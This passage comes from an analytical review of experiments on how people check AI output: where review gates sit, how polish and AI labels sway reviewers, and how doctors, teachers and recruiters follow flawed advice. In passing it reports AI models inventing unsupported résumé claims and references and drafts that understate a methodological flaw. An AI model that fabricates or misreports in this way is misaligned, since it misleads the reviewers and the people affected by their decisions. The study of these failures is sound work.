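Each job description invited a false claim by including a requirement that the candidate did not meet. Among the 57 reviewed résumés where Takano could measure this, 27 contained the false claim before review and 1 did afterwards. With the guardrail, 3 of 57 did. The reviewer's written procedure ended with a check of every job requirement against the résumé, which may explain why review removed these errors much more often than other plausible inventions. Telling the reviewer where to look seems to have helped, although the experiment had no reviewer without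 that instruction for comparison.

The reviewer was also the author, who knew how the experiment worked and had an answer sheet listing every true claim and many tempting false ones. An ordinary recruiter would have neither advantage. But Takano had no software to line up the new sentences with the old ones, and suggests that better tools would raise the catch rate. One person's results can't show how much reviewers differ. The reviewer also approved one résumé without making the required edits, and added an unsupported claim to another that had none.

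The counts are somewhat uncertain. The AI judge was right about whether a résumé contained any unsupported claim for 18 of the 20 résumés sampled. The disputed cases involved embellishments, so a sensible recruiter might accept some of the 111 new claims that survived.

Output from newer models may still need a review gate. With the original prompt and no review, Claude Fable 5 still put unsupported claims in 90% of résumés, 4.65 on average, though it invented no identities.

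Takano recommends combining the guardrail with human review but did not test the combination. Its effect can't be predicted by simply multiplying the 2.82 and 0.92 figures. Most claims that get past the guardrail are plausible additions, which the reviewer removed only about half the time. They would also be rarer, at about one per résumé instead of seven, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

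### Three gates in a research workflow

Takano cites a larger experiment on AI-assisted social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns a dataset into a finished research paper. A person must approve the research question, then the method for showing cause and effect, and finally publication. The first two gates come before the final statistical results, so the person can't choose a question or method because the answer looks exciting. An early gate can therefore keep polished output from swaying the reviewer, because that output doesn't exist yet.

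The main experiment had 200 runs on four datasets. Without gates, 72% of runs ended in a critical failure, such as an unworkable question, an invented reference or a conclusion the results did not support. With the gated system, 16% did. The gap was widest for Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%.

However, the gated system also used fixed code to prepare the data and run the statistics, whereas the comparison system let the AI write its own. To separate the effects of gating and fixed code, Zhu and colleagues did another 80 runs, 20 with each combination.

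| Share of runs that failed | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code reduced failures by 25 or 35 percentage points, depending on whether there were human gates. The gates reduced failures by 15 or 25 points. The code therefore had a larger effect than the human attention mentioned in the paper's title. The gates' effect amounts to three runs out of 20 in one comparison and five in the other, which could easily be chance.

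The definition of failure also favours the gates. If a person refused to approve a flawed study, the researchers counted the run as a success, because the flaw went no further. This is a reasonable way to measure a gate, but a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. Independent experts found that 35 of the 100 gated runs in the main experiment lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. So at least 19 flawed runs counted as successes, presumably because someone stopped them. If people stopped exactly those 19, then 16 of the 81 studies that got through were flawed, or about 20%. The figures don't show how many sound studies people refused.

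One of the refusals shows why a late gate was still necessary. The AI proposed to study whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. The question was sensible and passed the first gate. A statistical test then showed that the two groups had been diverging before the scheme started, so the comparison could not isolate its effect. The AI's early drafts understated this problem, and the person at the last gate refused publication. A reviewer at the first gate could have had doubts about the comparison but would not have had the test result.

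The experiment switched all three gates on or off together, so it can't show which of them produced the effect. Zhu and colleagues also did not record how long people spent at each gate or what they looked at.

### Checking the plan or checking the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied human involvement in planning and in execution separately. It analysed results from 248 people, recruited online, who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

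| Where people could intervene | All six tasks done correctly, on average | Setting alarms (sound plan) | Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | Planning a trip (sound plan, frequent error later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 54% | 95% | 0% | 6% |
| Plan only | 47% | 75% | 10% | 3% |
| Actions only | 53% | 89% | 0% | 23% |
| Both | 56% | 82% | 13% | 22% |

The overall averages did not differ significantly, and the individual tasks show why. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Some participants who could edit the plan fixed this, but those who could only check the actions never recovered the missing transaction. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only participants who could check the actions had a chance to correct that.

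The alarm task shows that an early checkpoint can do harm. The plan was already correct, but people who edited it often made it worse. Editing also lowered the quality of the other two sound plans.

Among participants who could not edit the plans, at most 21% distrusted any one of the three flawed plans. He and colleagues suggest that these plans were plausible enough to mislead people. An early checkpoint doesn't avoid the problem of polish if the plan under review is already well written. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the accuracy figures are out of date. A current agent would probably write sound plans more often, so people would have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a sound plan worse.

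The case for early checks is clearer when studies measure time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person tried both a single check at the end and several checks along the way. The researchers planted errors at different steps and placed the intermediate checks using a model that weighs checking time against the time needed to find an error and redo the work.

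Redoing the work takes the most time. In their image editing task, an agent took 12 steps of about ten seconds each. If the second step goes wrong and the user notices only at the end, the agent has to repeat 11 steps, or about 110 seconds of work. If the user notices after the fourth step, it repeats only three, or about 30 seconds.

On average, intermediate checks cut the total time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was 38% quicker because people only had to consider the most recent steps. Four in five participants preferred the intermediate checks. Zhou and colleagues did not report whether people caught more errors, so their result supports earlier checks only as a way to reduce rework. If the AI can regenerate a purchasing recommendation in two minutes,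 that saving may be trivial compared with the cost of a wrong order.

### Looking back at the steps from the end

A final reviewer can also inspect earlier steps without stopping the pipeline at each one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested this with software that turns an agent's completed work into a diagram in which the reviewer can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether tasks such as screening CVs or sorting customer reviews had succeeded. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and in 7 of 23 without it.

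The diagram helped most when the error was in the process. In one task, the instructions mixed up two groups of news articles, so the agent sent each group to the wrong place. Five of six participants noticed this with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. Three of six participants caught that with the diagram and two of six without it. The £80 chair price is the same kind of error as the fictional place. A diagram of the purchase would show extraction, comparison and ranking in the right order, even though a wrong price passed through all three steps.

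Wu and colleagues also recorded what participants actually checked.

| What participants did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No checks that the researchers observed | 0 of 3 |
| Checked only the output | 1 of 10 |
| Checked only the workflow diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Checked the output and the diagram separately | 4 of 8 |
| Compared one source of information with another | 17 of 23 |

Comparing sources appears to work far better than reading any one of them. The comparisons include ten sessions without the diagram, in which people checked the output against something else, such as the original instructions, and were right six times.

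But participants chose their own strategy. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to find errors, and someone who already suspects a problem has a reason to look further. The researchers controlled only whether the diagram was available, so the comparison of 15 against 7 is better evidence than anything in the table. Every task participants reviewed contained an error, so the study can't show whether the diagram causes false alarms.

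Other experiments suggest that showing people the steps may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

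A reviewer's activity can be an equally misleading sign of review quality. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the specific evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. A log of how many files each reviewer opened would not have distinguished good reviews from bad ones.

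### What early reviewers cannot see

Together, these experiments support an early gate for errors that already exist at that point and that the reviewer can check against a source. The error is still in a simple form, and correcting it saves later work. The evidence that people catch more errors this way is weaker. Takano measured an early gate but had no late one for comparison, Dhaundiyal and colleagues assumed that errors were caught rather than measuring it, and Zhou and colleagues measured time. He and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of human gates, and they found no consistent overall benefit from either position.

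An early reviewer cannot catch errors that arise later. The mismatched itinerary did not exist when people edited the trip plan, and neither did the failed statistical test when someone approved the insurance question. In the chair purchase, correcting every extracted price does not stop a later comparison from giving too much weight to delivery time. A final review is therefore still useful after a good midpoint review, especially if the final reviewer can open the sources.

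A proper trial would plant the same errors at known steps and randomly assign reviewers to a midpoint gate, a final gate or both. Total reviewing time should be equal across the groups, since two gates could otherwise catch more errors because reviewers spent twice as long. At each position, only some reviewers should have the source documents, to separate the effect of the gate's position from that of better evidence. Most outputs should be sound, both to measure false alarms and to keep errors as rare as they are in real work. Researchers should also follow each case to the end and count the wrong decisions that would have gone ahead, because some missed errors don't affect the decision.

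Such a trial would need about 150 planted errors at each gate position to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 75% one, and more if the same reviewer handles many of them. If 5% of outputs are flawed, that means about 3,000 outputs per position. Only 60 résumés passed through Takano's first gate, and Zhu and colleagues had 20 runs in each combination of gates and code.

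## Experiments on polish and AI labels

Wherever a company puts its review gate, a recommendation's appearance may affect how carefully the reviewer checks it. Several experiments keep the content fixed and change either its appearance or the reviewer's belief about who produced it. In the chair purchase, a test of polish would show one reviewer the £80 price in rough notes and another the same price on a formatted page. A test of labels would give both reviewers the same page but tell one that an AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did.

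### One proposal in three versions

The most direct test of polish comes from Atlassian, a company that sells software for teamwork. Its researchers asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's draft proposal for reducing IT support requests from staff. The proposal was to build a self-help website, and the researchers had planted two flaws in it: it had no plan for getting employees to use the website, and it measured success by website visits instead of by a fall in support requests. The first flaw is an omission, while the second is visible on the page, though readers notice it only if they ask whether website visits show that the problem has gone away.

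Each person saw one of three versions of the same proposal, chosen at random. The first had no AI polish. The second was polished, with clean formatting and business language. The third was the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

| | Unpolished | Polished | Polished, with the "Early Draft" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who rated it highly finalised | about 15% | 37% | 21% |
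| Readers who thought the author put in high effort | about 38% | 64% | 69% |
| Willingness to give feedback | baseline | 18% lower | back to baseline |
| Readers who pointed out the missing adoption plan | baseline | 22% fewer | no figure given |
| Readers who pointed out the wrong measure | baseline | 15% fewer | no figure given |

The two percentages for the unpolished version are calculated from Atlassian's report that polish made a high rating 2.5 times as likely for finality and 1.7 times as likely for effort. Atlassian says the AI label "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish, but its figures for the labelled version cover finality, effort and willingness to give feedback, not the flaws.

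The missing detection rates also make it hard to judge how reliable the main result is. If half of the readers of the unpolished version pointed out the wrong measure, a 15% drop would lower that share to 42.5%. With about 300 readers per version, a difference of that size would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Atlassian calls the drop in flaw detection significant but gives no margin of error.

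People spent 62% more time reviewing the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so haste doesn't explain the flaws they missed. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, people spent less time on a statement when the AI was certain. The polished text was probably also longer, by about 12% if both of Atlassian's figures describe reading alone, so the researchers probably did not hold the wording completely fixed.

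Managers and people aged 46 or over noticed the flaws about as often in either version, while detection fell steeply among entry-level staff and people under 30. Atlassian thinks experience protects people, but dividing 300 readers by age or rank leaves fairly small groups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop among managers or older readers.

Other reasons for caution are that this is a company's own study of one document and that a language model coded the free-text answers. If people criticised the polished draft in vaguer or politer terms, the model might have missed some real objections. Every version was flawed, so the experiment can't show whether polish also reduces false alarms.

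### Readability, length and tone

People tend to believe statements that are easy to read. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in either black or hard-to-read yellow on white. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but did not do so with the yellow ones.

AI writing might benefit from the same tendency. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, readers compared pairs of texts and found the human-written one easier to read only about 30% of the time. But Atlassian's polished proposal took longer to read, so ease of reading is unlikely to be why people missed its flaws. Formatting and business language can make a page look professional without making it easy to follow.

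Evaluators can also mistake length for quality. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at the NeurIPS 2022 conference in which evaluators rated reviews of scientific papers higher when researchers had made the reviews longer without adding useful information. This shows that length affects ratings, but not that it conceals errors.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, each with a step-by-step analysis, and asked them whether each answer was correct. They had planted an error in the conclusion of seven answers. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

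The evidence for an advantage of medium length is weak. The researchers sorted existing answers by length instead of writing each answer at three lengths. With only seven wrong answers, each length group contained two or three on average, so one unusually easy question could produce the whole pattern. The low catch rates are more interesting because the planted conclusions contradicted the reasoning just above them. Some participants remarked on a sudden switch at the end, but many accepted the conclusion anyway.

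The best evidence on assured tone comes from an older paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). Researchers instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowdworkers found with those found by more expert annotators. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. When the models wrote unassertively, crowdworkers thought the output contained more factual errors than usual, while the experts found fewer. The comparison is imperfect because the unassertive models also refused to answer more often, in 24% of cases against 3.5%.

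Tone is a poor guide for reviewers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40% of the time. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Effort, finality or hidden gaps

Reviewers might report fewer flaws in a polished document for at least three reasons. They may assume that the author has already done the hard thinking. They may think the document is finished, so criticism is unwelcome or too late. Or the smooth text may hide gaps, such as a missing adoption plan.

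*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research done with AI agents, argues that readers could once learn something about the work behind a draft from its roughness, and that this information disappears when every manuscript looks professional. Atlassian's readers did credit the polished proposal with more effort than the unpolished one. But they gave the "Early Draft" version the highest effort ratings and were as willing to criticise it as the unpolished one. If they had held back criticism because they believed the author had put in more effort, the label should not have made them more willing to criticise.

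Hidden gaps would explain why people read the polished version slowly and still missed more. They would also fit the results of Friedman and colleagues, whose participants overlooked contradictions in short, orderly answers. But the label didn't change the proposal's text, so the gaps were just as hidden. If Atlassian is right that the label removed nearly all of the effect, hidden gaps can't be the main cause unless the label also made people read more critically.

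Perceived finality fits these results best. The label cut the share of readers who saw the proposal as highly finalised from 37% to 21%, close to the unpolished version's 15%, and readers' willingness to criticise returned. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use, analysing 9,830 conversations with its AI model, Claude. In the 12.3% of conversations that produced something like a document or an app, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7) or question the model's reasoning (by 3.1). Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished if it looks finished, but also that they may have tested the output elsewhere or that accuracy may have mattered less in these tasks.

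The evidence for finality still depends heavily on one Atlassian experiment, in which the label came with a request for feedback. People may have responded to the request and ignored the word "draft". Atlassian would have needed to test the label alone to separate the two effects.

Atlassian also measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they noticed. Someone who sees that the adoption plan is missing might say nothing if the proposal seems final. Willingness to give feedback fell by 18%, about as much as the number of reported flaws, so polish may have discouraged people from reporting flaws as much as it kept them from noticing them. An unreported flaw gets through either way, but the remedies differ. Asking for objections helps when people have noticed a problem and kept quiet, but it does little for someone reading about the £80 chairs, because nothing on the page shows that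 the price is wrong.

Calling a finished recommendation an early draft is also inaccurate, and if a company used that label on everything, its staff would presumably stop believing it. A more accurate label might say that nobody has checked the prices against the suppliers' documents, but none of these experiments tested a label like that.

### Abstracts that needed fewer edits

People who are free to rewrite a text also change it less when it is polished. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of research papers. Some were the published originals, and GPT-4o had written others from extracts of the same papers. Each participant edited three abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of the three. The researchers told only some participants where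 their abstracts came from.

When participants didn't know the source of the abstracts, they made fewer changes to the AI abstracts, which they found more readable, than to the human ones. When they knew the source, they edited both kinds by similar amounts, mainly because they changed the human abstracts less. In one example from the paper, the edit distance, a measure of how much an editor changed, was 300 for a human abstract without source information and 100 with it. For the AI version of the same abstract, it was 99 without source information and 120 with it.

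Reviewers who did not know the source accepted AI and human writing about equally often. The results only partly support Hazra and colleagues' conclusion that beliefs about AI authorship, more than actual quality, drove much of the editing. The biggest difference in editing arose when participants had not been told who wrote what, and the researchers themselves attribute that difference to readability. Telling participants the source did change how they treated human writing, perhaps because they respected another author's work.

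The abstracts had no planted errors, so making fewer edits was not necessarily a mistake. The study shows that people make fewer changes to readable text, even when they have a financial reason to improve it. Participants with PhDs were an exception and edited the AI abstracts more extensively.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

A label can also affect how people treat an obvious error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggested mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that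 a colleague had suggested the mark and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, human label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought an AI had given the mark. The researchers estimated the difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, compared with 14% in the simple averages. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate test did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

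The label matters less than how badly the teachers did overall. Even with a checklist that practically gave them the answer, they left about half to two thirds of the original three-point error in their marks. They corrected lenient errors least, and by about the same amount under both labels.

The role of perceived competence is less clear. After marking, teachers rated a human colleague as more able than an AI in both scenarios. The gap was smaller when the mark was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a measured attitude, they attributed 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and, in a separate estimate, 47% to perceived responsibility.

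Goulas and colleagues explain the ability result by saying that the AI label made the grader seem more competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able on average. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so those who had left a mark unchanged may have rated the grader more highly to justify their decision. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

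### Other labels, other results

An experiment with written arguments gave almost the opposite result. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma. Everyone saw comments from the same collection, but the stated source differed.

| Stated source | Average logic rating of comments with a fallacy, out of 5 |
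|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None given | 2.40 |

People were much more forgiving of bad arguments when they thought a human was the main author. They also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. The label made little difference to their ratings of sound comments. People who saw the AI label gave ratings close to those of people who saw no label, so the human label made people more lenient, rather than the AI label making them stricter.

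Goulas and colleagues had no group without a label, so their result could mean either that teachers deferred to the AI or that they felt freer to overrule a colleague. The two studies also used different tasks. People may expect a machine to mark strictly and consistently but trust a human more to make a sensible argument. That would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

With computer code, the AI label seems to matter less. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), developers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the code's author was junior or senior and whether they had used AI. The author's seniority biased the reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not.

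An AI label can change what reviewers look for even when it doesn't change their ratings. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing code with an AI label. The overall review process stayed similar, but some reviewers changed their priorities. One developer searched AI code for logical errors because they thought it might pass the automatic tests and still be wrong. A test manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, but more quality problems. The same label could therefore lead these two reviewers to miss different errors.

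### Reviewers who like AI

In the marking experiment, teachers' general distrust of AI did not protect them from its harsh errors. Megalokonomou said that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). A larger experiment found that distrust did help, at least in comparisons between reviewers.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that real models make. Each screen showed one figure and the table it came from, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. Each participant checked ten figures. The researchers scored only the last seven, and four of those figures were wrong.

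The experiment varied three conditions:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. This made no meaningful difference either.
- Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

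Someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time, so 66% to 68% accuracy is not impressive. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of violations of the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were on the screen. In one table the AI's figure was right, but seeing that required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it.

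The £80 chair price resembles a number from the wrong category because it is a real price, but for a different order size. However, the 77% catch rate comes from people who had the source table in front of them.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a survey that 1,230 of the participants completed. People with more negative views of AI caught more of its errors than people with positive views, and were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for demographics and time spent. They could not assign attitudes at random, though, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Every figure was also labelled as AI-generated, so the experiment can't show whether sceptics would have been just as strict with a human colleague's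 figures.

Three of these studies found similar differences by age. In the emissions task, participants aged 35 or over missed fewer errors than younger ones, and the AI label clearly affected teachers under 51 but not older ones. Both results fit Atlassian's finding about older staff. Experience is a less convincing explanation than Atlassian suggests, because Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference by years of teaching. They also advise caution about their age result, since the margins of error overlap.

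Whether a company should choose sceptics as reviewers depends partly on how many of the outputs are flawed. The sceptics in the emissions task also rejected more correct figures, and they did well overall partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic stops 10 more of every 100 flawed outputs than an enthusiast does, and wrongly rejects 5 more of every 100 sound ones. If 57% of outputs are flawed, the sceptic makes about 3.6 more correct decisions per 100. If only 5% are flawed, the sceptic makes about 4 fewer. The sceptic is then the better choice only if a missed flaw does at least nine or ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

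## Experiments on professionals given wrong recommendations

The Greek teachers who left wrong marks uncorrected suggest that expertise is not enough to catch AI errors. It should protect a reviewer better than a general suspicion of AI, since a doctor can recognise a wrong diagnosis without looking anything up. In several other experiments, researchers gave doctors and office professionals AI advice or drafts whose quality the researchers already knew. The doctors let many errors through, and in two of the studies the participants' final work was worse than the AI's.

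### Doctors with optional advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference material or neither. Half of the doctors got sound recommendations for all six patients. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

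Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors planted in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points (margin of error about 8 to 20) and 18.3 points (about 10 to 27). The margins are wide because each group had only 22 doctors.

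These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the sound cases, they diagnosed only about 62% of the flawed cases correctly, a drop of 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI. The advice can't have misled doctors who never opened it. If the whole drop came from those who did, their accuracy on the flawed cases fell by about 41 points, to about half.

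It is less clear how much of this gap was harm, because both groups had AI advice and nobody knows how the doctors would have done alone. If they would have been right 75% of the time, then sound advice added about 15 points and flawed advice took away about 13, so about half of the gap would be help that the group given flawed advice never received. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 111 novice medical students received misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement, so flawed advice seems to do at least novices some harm.

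Everyone in the Qazi trial had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show whether training affects automation bias, although *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a newsletter article for doctors, cites it as evidence that training made no difference. Skitka's second cockpit experiment compared trained and untrained people, and those trained about the bias followed fewer wrong directives. The doctors' results do show that 20 hours of training isn't enough. A follow-up trial with 72 trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, therefore tested a change to how they received the advice.

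### Fabricated statements

Doctors in the Qazi trial had to produce their own diagnosis, whereas a reviewer at a checkpoint has the narrower job of finding flaws in a text. A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* tested junior clinicians on that narrower job. According to Ashoo, they took part in simulated patient encounters in which they looked for fabricated statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the fabricated statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

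The 13% of clinicians who found no fabrications may have been no more careless than the rest. If every clinician had the same 15.8% chance of spotting each fabrication and saw a dozen of them, about 13% would find none by chance. In that case, a hospital that replaced its worst reviewers might gain very little.

Detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher, but the stakes were only described in a written scenario, and a clinician treating a real patient might check more. The result matters for companies that expect reviewers to be more careful with expensive decisions. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, a cash bonus for accuracy also made no meaningful difference.

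Reviewers are much better at catching errors in some machine-written records. *For the record*, a review of voice-based note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence nonsensical, and the doctor who dictated the note may remember what they said. A statement fabricated by a language model usually makes sense, and the reviewer usually has no memory of what it should say.

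### Flawed messages that went out unedited

A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closer to an ordinary review gate. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 practising primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a serious flaw:

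- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four flawed AI-generated drafts and, on average, missed the flaws in two thirds of them. For each draft, at least 13 doctors missed the flaw, and between 35% and 45% sent the message unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four.

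The figures also show that editing a draft is weak evidence of having checked it. At least 13 doctors missed the flaw in each draft and at most 9 sent that draft unedited, so at least 4 doctors per draft made edits without correcting the error.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one flawed message. Nobody had told them about the errors. A hospital that asked its own staff whether review was working would hear roughly the same opinion.

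The symptoms of the two missed emergencies were in the patient's message, and a primary-care doctor knows what they can mean. Even with the message available, the doctors' final review failed most of the time. Putting the price list on the same screen as the chair recommendation should help, but the buyer also has to read it before settling on the £80 in the draft.

### Following a biased shortlist

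Some flaws, such as racial bias, can't be seen in any single recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied racial bias in hiring advice with 528 people recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had matched these four on quality in a separate test. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and they discarded any trial in which a participant chose that candidate.

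With three places to fill from four equally good candidates, every participant had to favour one group by two to one. The question was whether they favoured the same group as the AI. The recommendations came from the researchers, who based the moderate level of bias on what real language models did with similar résumés. These are the estimates for well-paid jobs:

| Advice shown | AI recommendations for white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
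|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and resisted a little when the bias was total. The results for low-paid jobs were similar. When the AI recommended only white candidates, 85% of people chose mostly white candidates, compared with 14% when it recommended no white candidates.

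Believing the advice was bad gave limited protection against following it. People who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended no white candidates. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, although most participants had little of it and none took part as a professional recruiter.

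The 90% is not comparable with a catch rate. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not make the shortlist worse, and a participant with no preference could reasonably use the advice to break the tie. Although each shortlist was defensible, the pattern across shortlists was harmful, and each participant saw only one shortlist at each level of bias.

Even a careful reviewer can't reliably detect a consistent bias between similar candidates by examining recommendations one at a time. Detecting it requires comparing decisions across cases. If the candidates were equally qualified, an auditor would need roughly 30 to 35 shortlists to have an 80% chance of telling a 74% preference from an even split. Real candidates differ, so a real audit would need more cases and some way to account for qualifications. An audit of a purchasing system that favours supplier B in every close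 contest would also have to compare decisions across cases and account for differences between the bids.

### Good output made worse

Reviewers can also damage sound output, as some participants in the planning experiment by He and colleagues did when they edited plans that were already correct. Two larger sets of results suggest that this could become common as AI improves, but neither involved people simply approving or rejecting a finished recommendation.

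In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do short professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. Some worked alone, and others could use one of 13 language models of varying strength. Experienced people in the same fields graded the results from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, those without AI averaged 3.52 and those with it 4.34.

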